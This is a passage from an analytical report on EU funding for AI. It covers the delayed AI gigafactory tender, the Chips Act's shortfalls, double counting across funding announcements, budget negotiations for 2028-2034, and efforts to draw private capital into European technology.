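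The number of chips supports the same conclusion. McNeil gave a minimum of 100,000 for every site, but the tender sets that minimum only for the three larger ones, so the seven sites together would need at least 600,000 chips rather than 700,000. Even for 600,000, €30 billion comes to only €50,000 per chip, about half of what Jensen Huang's cost estimate implies.

Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that sites of this size would more than double the EU's AI compute, though the increase may be slightly smaller. Europe's estimated 1.5 gigawatts is equivalent to roughly 750,000 modern chips, so 600,000 more would nearly double it. The increase would be far greater relative to the AI factories alone.

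Under the regulation, the EU and member states receive computing time in proportion to what they pay. Public bodies and small companies working on innovation can use the EU's share for free. EuroHPC can also award it by competition to projects that develop open frontier models. The consortium sells the rest of the capacity commercially, so most of the chips in a publicly supported gigafactory would serve paying customers.

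### Why the gigafactories are late

The call for tenders came more than half a year later than planned. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking had scheduled it for the last quarter of 2025, and the Commission and the EIB moved it to early 2026 in their agreement. It opened at the end of July, with bids due on 12 November.

Three weeks before that date, the organisers postponed the deadline to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that they had received no bids. Companies usually submit large bids in the last few days, so this was probably less serious than it sounds. On 5 November, the organisers postponed the deadline again, to 4 February 2027, but only for the smaller sites of Lot 1. EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the second delay to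 member states needing time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments.

The regulation requires a member state to commit its share before the call opens, so that bidders know how much public money they can expect. More than three months after the opening, some governments had still not done so. Eighteen had signed the joint procurement agreement, but that did not settle how much each would pay.

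Portugal shows how large the national bill can become. According to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026), the country wants a gigafactory at the Atlantic port of Sines and has offered up to €200 million for computing time, which EuroHPC would match. That amount is the EU's maximum for the first phase of a Lot 2 site. To get the full EU contribution in the second phase, Portugal or its partners would have to find up to €800 million more.

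The missing commitments are consistent with the budget dispute that Stanciuc blamed for the delay. Four fifths of the planned public money belongs to phase two, and governments can hardly promise to match an EU contribution of unknown size. Bidders face the same uncertainty when they ask banks for billions in loans.

The plan is better described as delayed than stalled, though, because companies kept preparing bids. Three days after the Dublin meeting, Nokia and four other firms announced a joint bid for a gigafactory spread across the Nordic and Baltic countries. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reports that they had chosen sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia but not yet in Sweden. The seven gigafactories that von der Leyen described as being planned are openings in a tender, and some bidders have not finished choosing locations.

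Companies have shown strong interest from the start. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The Commission later raised the number of planned sites from five to seven because so many countries wanted one, Euronext reported. But the informal proposals did not commit anyone to pay. In the formal tender, a consortium must show that it has financing and customers.

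EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and have them operating within 18 months. Because Lot 1 bids could arrive as late as February, the first sites would probably open in the second half of 2028, and only at their phase-one size. Phase one would total 220,000 chips across the programme, a little over a third of the final number.

### The Chips Act as a test of an earlier pledge

Through the European Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023, the Commission wanted to raise the EU's share of the world chip market from about 10% to 20% by 2030. It spoke of €43 billion in public and private investment, but only about €3.3 billion was to come from the EU budget, largely from Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme. Most of the rest depended on national governments subsidising chip plants and on companies deciding to build them.

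The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, concluded in *The EU's strategy for microchips* (April 2025) that the EU was very unlikely to reach 20%. The Commission itself forecast that the share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030, less than a fifth of the planned increase. The auditors wrote that the EU would have needed to roughly quadruple its production capacity by 2030 to reach the target.

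The auditors estimated total funding under the Chips Act at €86 billion up to 2030, twice the Commission's headline figure. The Commission was responsible for €4.5 billion, about 5% of that total, and had no mandate to coordinate national governments' spending. The leading chip makers had budgeted €405 billion for investment between 2020 and 2023. Europe could exceed the sum it had announced and still fall far short of its market-share goal, because market share depends on what competitors do. The same applies to the reported target of 15% of the world's AI compute.

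The auditors also warned that the policy relied on a few very large projects. Intel had planned to spend about €30 billion on two plants in Magdeburg, and the German government had promised nearly €10 billion in subsidies. Intel cancelled the project in July 2025 as its business deteriorated. A €7.5 billion plant that STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries had announced for Crolles, in France, also stalled, although the Commission had approved the French subsidy. Other projects have gone ahead, including a plant in Dresden that the Taiwanese company TSMC and three European partners are building for more than €10 billion, half of it German state aid. They planned to start production in 2027.

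The Commission has since proposed a second Chips Act as part of its June 2026 package on technological sovereignty. It also launched the €525 million chip design platform in November. European firms earn less than 1% of global chip design revenue, according to Euronews' *Europe is betting €525 million on chip design start-ups* (2026).

Gigafactories are in some ways easier to build than chip plants. A data centre can be built in a year or two with chips bought from established suppliers, whereas a chip plant takes longer and its operator must master a difficult manufacturing process. But the financing is similar, with a small EU contribution, matching national money and a much larger private sum that companies can withdraw if their plans change.

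### What each pledge has produced

| Pledge | Announced sum | EU's own money | Amount committed | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvestAI (2025) | €200 billion, including about €150 billion in private pledges | €50 billion promised, with no budget line of its own | No overall figure; about €1 billion for gigafactories | No gigafactory; the private investment is not tracked |
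| AI factories (2024) | About €2 billion at first, later about €2.6 billion | Roughly half | About €2.6 billion, including national money | 19 centres selected and serving users, with some new machines still to come |
| AI gigafactories (2026) | €30 billion | Up to €5 billion | About €1 billion from the EU, which states must match | Nothing built and no winners chosen |
| Chips Act (2023) | €43 billion | About €3.3 billion | National aid approved for projects worth more than €30 billion, including Crolles | Plants under construction in Dresden and elsewhere; Magdeburg cancelled |

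The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. "Committed" also means different things in different rows. For the AI factories, it means money assigned to selected centres. For the gigafactories, it means part of the EU budget reserved for contracts the EU has yet to sign. The Chips Act figure includes companies' own investment plans, so a stalled plant can still be included.

### Does the EU count the same money more than once?

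Critics often complain that EU funding announcements repackage money from earlier ones. The rules and figures for AI funding show several kinds of overlap, but not all of them involve counting the same money twice.

The clearest case of double counting is in the Council of the European Union's regulation. If an AI factory expands into a gigafactory, the support it has already received counts towards the EU's 17%. Suppose a centre got €100 million from the EU as an AI factory and then won a place as a gigafactory. That €100 million would appear in the total for both schemes, although the EU had paid it only once. The rule sensibly stops a site from collecting the full subsidy twice, but it also makes the two totals add up to more than the EU spends.

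InvestAI and the gigafactories also overlap. The Commission included €20 billion for gigafactories in the €200 billion InvestAI plan of 2025, then presented a €30 billion gigafactory programme in 2026. Stan reports that the Nordic and Baltic bidders treat the €30 billion as part of InvestAI. Adding the €30 billion to the €200 billion counts most of the gigafactory money twice.

The division between EU and national money can also mislead. A member state may pay its share of a gigafactory, which is meant to match the EU's contribution, with grants from the Recovery and Resilience Facility (the EU's pandemic recovery fund) or with EU regional funds. Some EU money may therefore be labelled as national, but the combined public total stays the same. States that wanted to use the recovery fund had to transfer the money to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026.

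The regulation raised the limit on the EU's contribution to EuroHPC for 2021 to 2027 to €4.12 billion, about €1 billion more than the limit set in 2021. The increase comes from the existing budgets of Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe Programme and the Connecting Europe Facility, which pays for cross-border infrastructure. AI computing and quantum technology therefore gain about €1 billion, but other projects in those programmes lose the same amount.

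When the Commission launched InvestAI, it said the first funding would come from existing programmes. It has consistently used the word "mobilise", which does not commit it to new public money. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, describes the public contribution to gigafactories as a catalyst rather than the full financing. The rules also provide some protection against double counting. For example, a member state that gives EuroHPC free computing time on its machines cannot also claim the value of that time as part of its financial contribution.

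These points answer the charge that the EU has hidden where the money comes from, but the headline figures still cannot be added together. The EU's budget is more reliable because it records each commitment once, under the programme that pays for it.

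## How much could the next long-term budget contribute?

The most obvious source of EU money for AI after 2027 is the digital part of the European Competitiveness Fund. The Commission proposed about €55 billion for it, which would cover 11% of the €500 billion. The smaller budget that António Costa put to EU leaders in November 2026 would probably reduce that amount to about €46 billion, or 9%. AI would get only part of this money, because it would also fund chips, telecoms networks and cybersecurity. EU leaders have not agreed on either budget.

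### From the Commission's proposal to Costa's plan

The Commission proposed a long-term budget of a little under €2 trillion on 16 July 2025. Every government must agree to it and the Parliament must consent. The countries chairing the Council have been working on a "negotiating box", a draft of the leaders' agreement with square brackets around anything still open. Denmark produced the first draft in December 2025. Cyprus added amounts in June 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026), and cut the Commission's total by only 2%.

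Ireland proposed a larger cut in October, to €1.83 trillion, but governments did not accept that either. Costa and his team then met each member state separately. On 21 November, five days before a special budget summit, he proposed €1.78 trillion, almost €50 billion less than Ireland had, according to The Brussels Times' *EUCO President Costa wants to cut EU budget by over €200 billion* (2026).

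| Plan | Current prices | Constant 2025 prices | Change from the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, July 2025 | €1.99 trillion | €1.76 trillion | |
| Cyprus, June 2026 | €1.95 trillion | €1.73 trillion | −2% |
| Ireland, October 2026 | €1.83 trillion | €1.62 trillion | −8% |
| Costa, November 2026 | €1.78 trillion | €1.58 trillion | −10% |

Reports give the total of Costa's plan as either €1.58 trillion in constant 2025 prices or €1.78 trillion in current prices. The higher figure includes the inflation expected by the time the EU spends the money.

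The size of the cut confirms this. *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026) puts it at €204 billion in current prices, while *Bilancio pluriennale, Costa propone 181 miliardi di tagli* (Bonini, 2026) puts it at €181 billion. The Cypriot text totals €1,730 billion in 2025 prices, €32.8 billion less than the Commission proposed, according to *Presidency presents MFF negotiating box* (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). The Commission's proposal was therefore about €1,763 billion in 2025 prices, and subtracting €181 billion leaves €1,582 billion.

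The EU converts constant prices into current ones by adding 2% for each year, a rule that also appears in a Council of the EU draft of the Competitiveness Fund's regulation. This raises amounts for 2028 by 6% and amounts for 2034 by almost 20%. If the EU spent the same amount every year, the average increase would be 12.7%, which turns €1,582 billion into €1,783 billion. The conversions below use the same average.

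### What the European Competitiveness Fund would pay for

The fund would bring 14 existing programmes together under a single set of rules. They include the Digital Europe Programme, the digital part of the Connecting Europe Facility, InvestEU and the European Defence Fund. A document on IPEX, a website where the EU's parliaments exchange information, lists all 14.

Published totals for the Competitiveness Fund vary widely, mainly because they include different programmes. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission 2028-2034 budget proposal includes substantial increase for cyber digital programmes* gives €450.5 billion for the Commission's version, but its amounts for the fund's four policy areas add up to only €275.5 billion. The other €175 billion is the Commission's proposal for Horizon Europe, the research programme, which is closely tied to the fund but has its own budget.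 The €275.5 billion also seems to include roughly €40 billion for the Innovation Fund, which supports clean technology. Without Horizon Europe and the Innovation Fund, the Competitiveness Fund comes to about €235 billion in current prices.

Cyprus cut it by roughly 4% to 5%, to €199 billion in 2025 prices, or about €224 billion in current prices. This was more than twice its percentage cut to the whole budget.

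| Part of the fund, June 2026 text | 2025 prices | Current prices | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience and security, defence industry and space | €106.1 billion | €120 billion | 53% |
| Digital leadership | €43.6 billion | €49 billion | 22% |
| Clean transition and industrial decarbonisation | €22.3 billion | €25 billion | 11% |
| Health, biotechnology, agriculture and bioeconomy | €17.2 billion | €19 billion | 9% |
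| General objectives | €9.7 billion | €11 billion | 5% |

More than half of the fund would go to defence, security and space. Cuomo (2026) reports in *Eurodeputati chiedono un fondo competitività più strategico* that members of the Parliament's industry committee asked in November for the fund to be more strategic on defence. Digital technology would still receive far more than the roughly €8 billion that the Digital Europe Programme has in the current budget.

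These amounts are also only indicative. Under the June text, spending on a programme could differ from its planned total by up to 20% over the seven years. For a €224 billion fund, that is almost €45 billion in either direction, nearly as much as the whole digital allocation. The Commission, the Council and the Parliament could use this flexibility to give AI more money without reopening the long-term budget, provided another programme received less.

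### How much of the digital money is for AI?

The digital allocation has no separate amount for AI. Among AI projects, the gigafactories have the clearest claim on it, because the EU's contribution of up to €4 billion to their second phase depends on the next long-term budget. The full €4 billion would be about 8% of the €49 billion in the June text. Grants for adapting models to industrial uses, public supercomputers and support for AI start-ups could also count as AI spending. Chip design and fast data networks are harder to classify, because AI needs them but they also have many other uses.

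AI projects could also get money from other parts of the budget. Horizon Europe already helps pay for AI computing, and under the June text it would receive €149 billion in 2025 prices for research in all fields. The defence part of the Competitiveness Fund could pay for AI for drones or satellites. The largest item in the budget is €705 billion for national and regional plans, which mostly pay for farming and poorer regions. In these plans, governments are supposed to respond to the EU's recommendations, including those on digital policy, so some might use the money for a data centre.

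DIGITALEUROPE's *Amendments to the Competitiveness Fund and Horizon Europe* (2026), a paper from a technology trade association, argues that AI, chips and connectivity should receive money from all four areas of the Competitiveness Fund, not only the digital one. It also asks for at least 25% of the whole EU budget to go to critical technologies. Under the Commission's proposed budget, that share would be almost €500 billion, about the sum von der Leyen later named for AI. But it would mean taking a very large amount from farming, regional aid or defence, and the association's members would be among the recipients.

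The rules for choosing projects could also affect how much AI capacity the money buys. Governments agreed their position on the fund's regulation in June 2026, leaving the amounts to the budget talks. Science|Business' *Council agreement on Competitiveness Fund would give EU governments a central role* reports that they want funding to depend on the quality of proposals. They also want the Commission to monitor where the money goes and avoid "excessive and persistent geographical concentration", unless the location of existing industry justifies it. Spreading AI computing across many smaller sites could raise costs, because a few large sites with cheap electricity may be more efficient.

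### Grants, guarantees and equity

The Competitiveness Fund could support a company in several ways. With a grant, the company keeps the money if it meets the conditions. With a guarantee, the EU promises to cover part of a lender's losses. With equity, a public investor buys part of the company and shares in its profits or losses.

Governments have not set fixed shares for these. The June text requires at least €17 billion, in current prices, to go through ECF InvestEU, an instrument that offers guarantees and financial products such as loans and equity. It also appears to require the four policy areas to add at least 5% of their combined allocations, about €11 billion. The two amounts total about €28 billion, an eighth of the fund. The rest could be spent on grants and public purchases, or the Commission could move more of it into InvestEU. The text sets no minimum for equity. Cyprus drafted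 it months before the reports of an equity fund for AI and quantum companies.

The instrument could issue guarantees worth up to €70 billion. This amount can't meaningfully be added to the fund's €224 billion, because the EU sets aside only a fraction of a guarantee's value to cover expected losses. A guarantee can persuade a private lender to finance a data centre, but most of the money then comes from the lender, and the data centre's owner has to repay it.

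### Costa's cut to competitiveness

Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) report in *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding* that Costa's plan cuts the Commission's allocation for "competitiveness, prosperity and security" by about 16%. This budget heading covers the Competitiveness Fund and Horizon Europe, as well as student exchanges and transport and energy networks. The Commission proposed €589.5 billion for it in current prices, so the cut is about €94 billion. The heading makes up 30% of the Commission's budget but 46% of Costa's total cut.

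Only external action, which funds development aid and countries that want to join the EU, appears to lose a larger proportion. The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026) puts that cut at 21%. Spending outside the competitiveness heading, including external action, falls by about 8% on average, so farming, regional aid and administration must lose less than that. Cyprus's June text had made a similar choice. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency unveils Negotiating Box with figures* described it as largely sparing farm and regional money.

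The reason is probably political. Farm subsidies and regional aid already have recipients who depend on them, while the Competitiveness Fund does not exist yet. More than half of the EU's governments have also organised to defend farm and regional spending.

Costa's plan would raise funding for competitiveness by 120%, for defence by 232% and for Horizon Europe by 57% compared with the current long-term budget, The Brussels Times reports. The 120% increase is consistent with the 16% cut because the cut is measured against the Commission's proposal, not current spending.

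### What share of the €500 billion would this cover?

The table shows the digital part of the Competitiveness Fund as a share of €500 billion, assuming that Costa's 16% cut falls evenly on everything under the heading.

| Version of the budget | Digital money, current prices | Share of €500 billion | Digital money, 2025 prices | Share of €500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, July 2025 | €54.8 billion | 11.0% | €48.6 billion | 9.7% |
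| Cyprus, June 2026 | €49.1 billion | 9.8% | €43.6 billion | 8.7% |
| Costa, November 2026 | €46.0 billion | 9.2% | €40.8 billion | 8.2% |

Press accounts of von der Leyen's statement do not specify whether the €500 billion includes future inflation. If the figure is in today's prices, the right-hand columns give the fairer comparison.

The Commission's €54.8 billion is probably a little high, because its four policy areas seem to account for the whole fund, whereas the June text keeps almost €10 billion separate for general objectives. Calculated as in the June text, the Commission's digital funding would be closer to €51 billion in current prices, or 10.2% of €500 billion. Costa's cut would then reduce it to about €43 billion, or 8.6%.

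An even cut is also only an assumption, but Horizon Europe provides a rough check. The programme has about €93 billion in the current budget, so a 57% increase would bring it to €146 billion, 17% below the €175 billion that the Commission proposed. That cut is close to the average for the heading, if Costa's percentages are in current prices. Governments could still cut digital technology less than student exchanges, or more than defence.

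The share of the digital money that would go to AI is a bigger uncertainty than either of these. If half went to AI under Costa's plan, that would be €23 billion, less than 5% of the €500 billion. If all of it went to AI, along with a tenth of Horizon Europe, the total would be about €61 billion, or 12%. After the cut, even the entire Competitiveness Fund, including its money for defence and medicine, would cover less than 40% of the €500 billion.

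Costa's cut removes about €9 billion from the digital allocation, less than 2% of the €500 billion von der Leyen called for, so it makes little difference to the total. It could matter a good deal for individual projects, since €9 billion is more than twice what the EU has planned for the second phase of the gigafactories.

If the €500 billion had the same share of public money as the InvestAI and gigafactory plans, €125 billion to €167 billion of it would be public. Costa's whole digital allocation would cover 28% to 37% of that public money. National budgets or new EU borrowing would have to provide most of the rest, and several governments oppose more borrowing.

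### The governments that want a smaller budget

Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden are pushing for a smaller budget. Most of them pay more into the EU than they get back. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz considers even Costa's version too large. The Netherlands wants to keep its rebate, a discount on what it pays.

The current long-term budget is about €1.2 trillion in current prices. Costa's plan is almost 50% larger, which makes their complaint easy to understand, but part of the increase is inflation and another part goes on repaying old debt.

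Not all of the seven want less money for technology. Zhu and colleagues report that Merz and the Finnish prime minister, Petteri Orpo, asked the EU to prioritise competitiveness and defence, and that Orpo said Costa's cuts to both went too far. A smaller budget could provide more money for competitiveness only if farming and regional aid were cut much more than Costa proposed. Germany's preferred budget could therefore be better for AI than Costa's, even with a lower total, but the countries that depend on farming and regional aid would have to agree to it.

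### The Friends of Cohesion

The Friends of Cohesion, a group of 17 member states that includes Italy, Poland, Romania and Spain, defend regional aid and farm subsidies. Costa's plan would cut both below their current levels in constant prices. The Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, and the Romanian president, Nicușor Dan, represented the group at the November summit. Meloni said Italy could not accept paying more and receiving less.

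Their case is partly legal, because the EU treaties require a farm policy and a policy to reduce differences between regions, but not a fund for AI. The EU also allocates most farm and regional money to each country in advance, whereas companies and researchers would have to compete for money from the Competitiveness Fund. A government that gave up regional aid for AI funding would trade a known amount for a chance to win some of it back, in competition with countries that have more technology companies and larger research institutes.

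The dispute began soon after the proposal. Servia's *Competitiveness Fund and horizontal elements of MFF 2028-2034* described a divide between northern and western countries and eastern and southern ones when ministers first discussed the fund. Ireland was among the countries that wanted to maintain farm and regional funding, and a year later it had to broker a compromise between the two groups.

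### Macron and the Parliament

Emmanuel Macron called Costa's cuts a "strategic mistake", arguing that further reductions would limit investment in making European industry more competitive. This fits his call in Dublin for European AI companies to find their capital in Europe. But France is the largest recipient of EU farm subsidies, so he has less reason than Merz to pay for technology by cutting agriculture. A larger total budget would let him avoid choosing between the two, and Germany would have to pay a large part of it.

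The Parliament wants a larger budget too. Its lead negotiators rejected Costa's plan on the day he presented it. The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026) reports their calculation that the plan amounts to 0.97% of the EU's gross national income, excluding pandemic debt repayments, compared with 1.11% for the budget leaders agreed in 2020. One of the negotiators, Siegfried Mureșan, said the plan could not pay for new priorities such as competitiveness, defence and innovation without affecting farming and regional aid. On 25 November, members of the Parliament told Costa they would not approve the budget unless it grew, according to Euronews' *MEPs warn Costa* (2026).

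The Parliament measures the budget against the size of the economy, while the governments that want to cut it focus more on their own contributions. Under Costa's plan, national contributions would rise slightly, from 0.80% to 0.82% of national income on average, even though EU programmes would receive a smaller share of that income than in 2020. Debt repayments account for part of the difference.

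### Could the EU borrow the money?

Joint borrowing could raise a large sum for AI without an immediate increase in national contributions. The EU borrowed this way on the markets during the pandemic to finance a recovery fund called NextGenerationEU.

Merz wants no new EU debt, and the cost of the existing debt supports his argument. The June text sets aside €149 billion in 2025 prices for repayments and interest on the pandemic debt between 2028 and 2034, more than three times the digital part of the Competitiveness Fund. Repayments will continue until 2058. Borrowing for AI would add to these costs, and many of the chips it paid for would be obsolete within a few years. Thirty-year debt is easier to justify for roads and power lines, because people still use them while they pay it off.

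The argument for borrowing is that if AI raises productivity as much as its supporters expect, Europe could lose more by waiting for seven years of ordinary budgets than it would pay in interest. Governments would have to be fairly confident of that before borrowing, and Germany could still veto the plan, because the decision must be unanimous.

Cyprus included two smaller forms of borrowing in its text, both still in square brackets. One, Catalyst Europe, would offer governments €134 billion in loans for projects in their national plans. A government might use a loan for AI infrastructure, but would have to repay it itself. The other would let the EU borrow to lend to member states in a severe crisis, but falling behind in AI would be very unlikely to qualify.

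Merz does not rule out all joint borrowing. On 18 November the Commission proposed lending Ukraine up to €45 billion in 2027, and he insisted that every country share the cost of any joint borrowing for this. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia wanted to stay out, as they had with an earlier loan. Merz then said Germany would support the long-term budget only if they took part. Any EU money for AI after 2027 therefore also depends on the outcome of this dispute.

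### A levy on large technology companies

To limit what governments pay, Costa proposed five new sources of EU income: the digital revenues of large companies, carbon trading, a carbon charge on imports, electronic waste that countries fail to recycle, and tobacco. Together with existing revenue, they could bring in about €60 billion a year. In one of its two reports, The Brussels Times attributes all €60 billion to the new sources, which is probably a misreading.

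Much of the digital levy would fall on American companies that supply Europe with cloud computing, and the EU could use part of the revenue to support their European competitors. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, warned that the United States might retaliate. The Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, said the levy would damage European competitiveness. Luxembourg and Ireland both host the European headquarters of large American technology companies, so they have tax revenue and jobs to protect. The companies might also pass the levy on to European customers, including start-ups that rent computing power from them.

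A single member state could block the levy, in which case governments would have to pay more themselves or cut the budget further.

### The summit that ended early

EU leaders met in Brussels on 26 November for talks scheduled to last two days. The agenda published by the European Council (2026) lists the long-term budget, money for Ukraine and the leadership of the European Central Bank. It does not list AI or the proposal von der Leyen promised in Dublin.

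Costa held most of the talks in small groups. He met the seven governments that wanted a smaller budget, then the Friends of Cohesion, then leaders from six of the largest economies. Denmark, Sweden, Belgium and Austria skipped some later sessions in protest at the format, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026). The leaders gave up without an agreement early on 27 November, after more than 12 hours, and the second day of talks did not take place. A diplomat told Euronews the meeting was "a lot of political theatre", with little detailed negotiation.

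Iain Begg, an economist at the London School of Economics, called the problem a trilemma. Governments want a smaller budget, protection for farming and regional aid, and more money for competitiveness, but they cannot have all three. Costa's plan partly met each demand. It reduced the total, though not by enough for Germany. It cut farming and regional aid less than other areas, and increased competitiveness funding by less than the Commission had planned.

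### December and the French election

Leaders will discuss the budget again in Brussels on 17 and 18 December, and Merz has said the meeting could run over. Costa wants a deal by the end of the year so that the Council and the Parliament can pass the detailed laws during 2027 and spending can begin in January 2028. Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) casts serious doubt on whether leaders will reach a deal in time.

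The main reason for the deadline is France's presidential election, which takes place on 18 April and 2 May 2027. Macron cannot run again, and he has said he could not conclude the talks after 31 December because the vote would be too close. His successor would take over in the second half of 2027. Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, says she would halve France's net contribution, which would force other countries to pay more or accept a smaller budget. The threat puts more pressure to settle now on governments that want generous EU spending than on those that want to pay less. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has said he has no deadline, and Meloni also refuses to be bound by one.

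An agreement in 2027 would not be unusual. In the last round, leaders reached a deal in July 2020 and the Council adopted the budget that December, two weeks before it took effect. The law for the Digital Europe Programme came only in April 2021, four months after the programme's official start. A similar delay would push the first grants from the Competitiveness Fund well into 2028 or beyond.

If there is no agreement by the end of 2027, the EU treaties keep that year's spending limits in force, so the EU would not run out of money. But those limits reflect the old budget's priorities, and the Competitiveness Fund would still need its own law.

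## How could private capital be brought in?

Europe has enough savings to finance €500 billion of AI investment. Households keep around €10 trillion in bank deposits alone, twenty times that sum. But little of this money goes into the shares of young technology companies or into projects as risky as AI data centres. The EU can change financial rules to make such investments easier, invest alongside private funds, or take on part of the risk itself. It has tried taking on risk before, through a fund launched in 2015 that reported mobilising €503 billion. Auditors later found that this total was €131 billion too high, and nobody has established how much of the investment was new.

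### Why European savings rarely reach technology companies

radical centre's *What is the savings and investments union?* (2026) gives the €10 trillion figure. The money isn't idle, because banks lend much of it on as mortgages and as loans to established firms. Lending to a start-up suits them less. If the company fails, the bank can lose the whole loan, and if it succeeds, the bank earns only interest. Start-ups therefore need investors who buy shares and profit from the successes. A data centre with long-term customers is a better prospect for a bank, so deposits could finance AI infrastructure more easily than they could finance a model developer.

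Pension funds are big buyers of shares, but most EU countries pay pensions out of current contributions and have built up little to invest. The Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden are exceptions. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported in 2024 that the EU's pension assets equalled 32% of its annual output in 2022, compared with 142% in the United States. Member states can also set their own investment limits for pension funds.

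Insurers have more money, but EU rules make risky shares expensive for them to own. The standard capital charge is 39% for shares listed on a stock exchange and 49% for unlisted ones. Before adjustments, an insurer that puts €100 into a start-up must hold €49 of its own capital against possible losses. Relaxing these rules would weaken the protection they give policyholders.

Capital markets also remain largely national. Insolvency law, taxes on investments and much financial supervision differ between the 27 countries, so an investor backing companies in several of them needs legal advice in each.

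As a result, Europe has too few large funds for companies that already have a product and need €100 million or more to expand. According to Draghi, the EU accounts for 5% of the money that venture capital funds raise worldwide, compared with 52% for the United States. Funds usually put no more than about a tenth of their money into one company, so a €100 million investment requires a fund of about €1 billion. Foreign investors increasingly dominate large funding rounds, according to the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund*, and companies may then move abroad or come under foreign control.

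### What the Savings and Investments Union would change

The Commission adopted its strategy for the Savings and Investments Union in March 2025. It consists of separate measures at very different stages.

| Measure | Intended effect | Legal state in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Savings and investment accounts | Tax advantages encourage households to invest | A Commission recommendation, which governments may ignore; Spain created an account by decree-law in October 2026 |
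| Supplementary pensions | Employers enrol workers automatically, which builds up larger pension funds | A recommendation on enrolment, and Commission proposals to amend two EU pension laws |
| Insurers' capital rules | More shareholdings qualify for a lower capital charge of 22% | Adopted; the revised rules apply from 30 January 2027 |
| Securitisation | Banks sell bundles of loans to investors and can then lend more | Provisional agreement between the Council and the Parliament in October 2026 |
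| Market integration and supervision | Financial firms operate across borders more easily, with more supervision at EU level | The Council agreed its position on 9 October 2026 and must negotiate with the Parliament |

The Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026) describes the market integration package as the centrepiece. The Commission presented it in December 2025, and the Irish presidency wanted a final agreement by the end of 2026, according to a note from the Council of the EU. Under the ministers' position, the European Securities and Markets Authority would supervise the most important cross-border trading venues and major firms that settle or guarantee trades. National regulators supervise them now, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026).

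Ministers had argued for months about whether to centralise market supervision. According to Agence Europe's *Contrasting reactions from EU countries to plan for enhanced market supervision*, France and the Netherlands wanted a strong European supervisor, while Luxembourg's minister, Gilles Roth, said that centralising supervision "will not unlock the capital we need". Luxembourg has a large investment fund industry and its own regulator to protect, but Roth has a point about AI, because a single supervisor could make cross-border investing cheaper without making an unprofitable start-up a better investment.

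The securitisation deal could help AI infrastructure sooner. A bank that has lent to several data centres could sell those loans to insurers or pension funds and use the freed-up capital to lend to more, though it could also use that capital for mortgages. EUbusiness' *EU Council and Parliament strike deal to revitalise EU securitisation market* (2026) describes the agreement as provisional, so both institutions still had to adopt it formally.

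None of these measures directs savings towards AI, or even towards Europe. Moving 5% of household deposits into shares would shift €500 billion, but American companies make up roughly two thirds of the most widely used global share indices, so savers who bought global index funds would send most of the money to the United States. The Union could increase the supply of capital for European technology over a decade or so, but it can't be counted on to finance a particular programme.

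### The Scaleup Europe Fund

The Scaleup Europe Fund, which von der Leyen cited in Dublin, buys shares in growing companies and aims to raise about €5 billion. The Commission has committed €1 billion from Horizon Europe on equal terms with the other investors, so its money does not shield them from losses.

The other founding investors, according to the European Commission's *Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments* (2026), are:

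- Novo Holdings and the state-owned Export and Investment Fund of Denmark;
- APG, on behalf of the Dutch pension fund ABP;
- the German insurer Allianz and Sweden's Wallenberg Investments;
- CriteriaCaixa and Santander, with its venture capital firm Mouro Capital, from Spain;
- the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and two Italian foundations, Compagnia di San Paolo and Cariplo.

The Danish state fund has committed €200 million, according to *EIFO anchors EQT-managed European scaleup fund with €200m commitment* (Didymus, 2026). In August 2026, the Commission repeated the €5 billion target but did not say how much had been raised so far. Fundraising continues, and investors from outside Europe may be able to join.

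EQT, a Swedish private equity firm, manages the fund and chooses the investments on commercial grounds. EQT (2026) describes itself as Europe's largest investor in private markets, with €269 billion under management, and is putting some of its own money into the fund. Zamfir (2026), who interviewed the head of the investment committee, reports in *Încep finanțările de câte 30-300 milioane EUR pentru companiile tech europene* that each investment should be between €30 million and €300 million. The European Innovation Council, which provides the fund's legal structure, gives a figure of €100 million or more, including later top-ups. At €100 million to €300 million each, €5 billion would pay for 17 to 50 investments. AI companies would have to compete for them with firms in quantum computing, robotics, energy, space and biotechnology, among other fields.

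The fund has begun to invest, somewhat later than planned. In October 2025 the founders hoped to start in spring 2026 (ERA Portal Austria, 2025). The Commission completed the legal steps on 4 August 2026. A day later, EQT announced that the fund had co-led a €1 billion funding round for Iceye, a Finnish radar satellite operator (Law360, *Debevoise Guides EQT On €1B European Satellite Biz Funding*).

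Iceye's valuation had risen from €2.4 billion to more than €10 billion in half a year, according to *EQT:s nya jättefond gör debut, satsar på finskt spionsatellitbolag* (Staunstrup, 2026), so the company could probably have found other investors. The fund may have helped keep a European investor in a leading role, but its first deal is weak evidence that it reaches companies private capital neglects.

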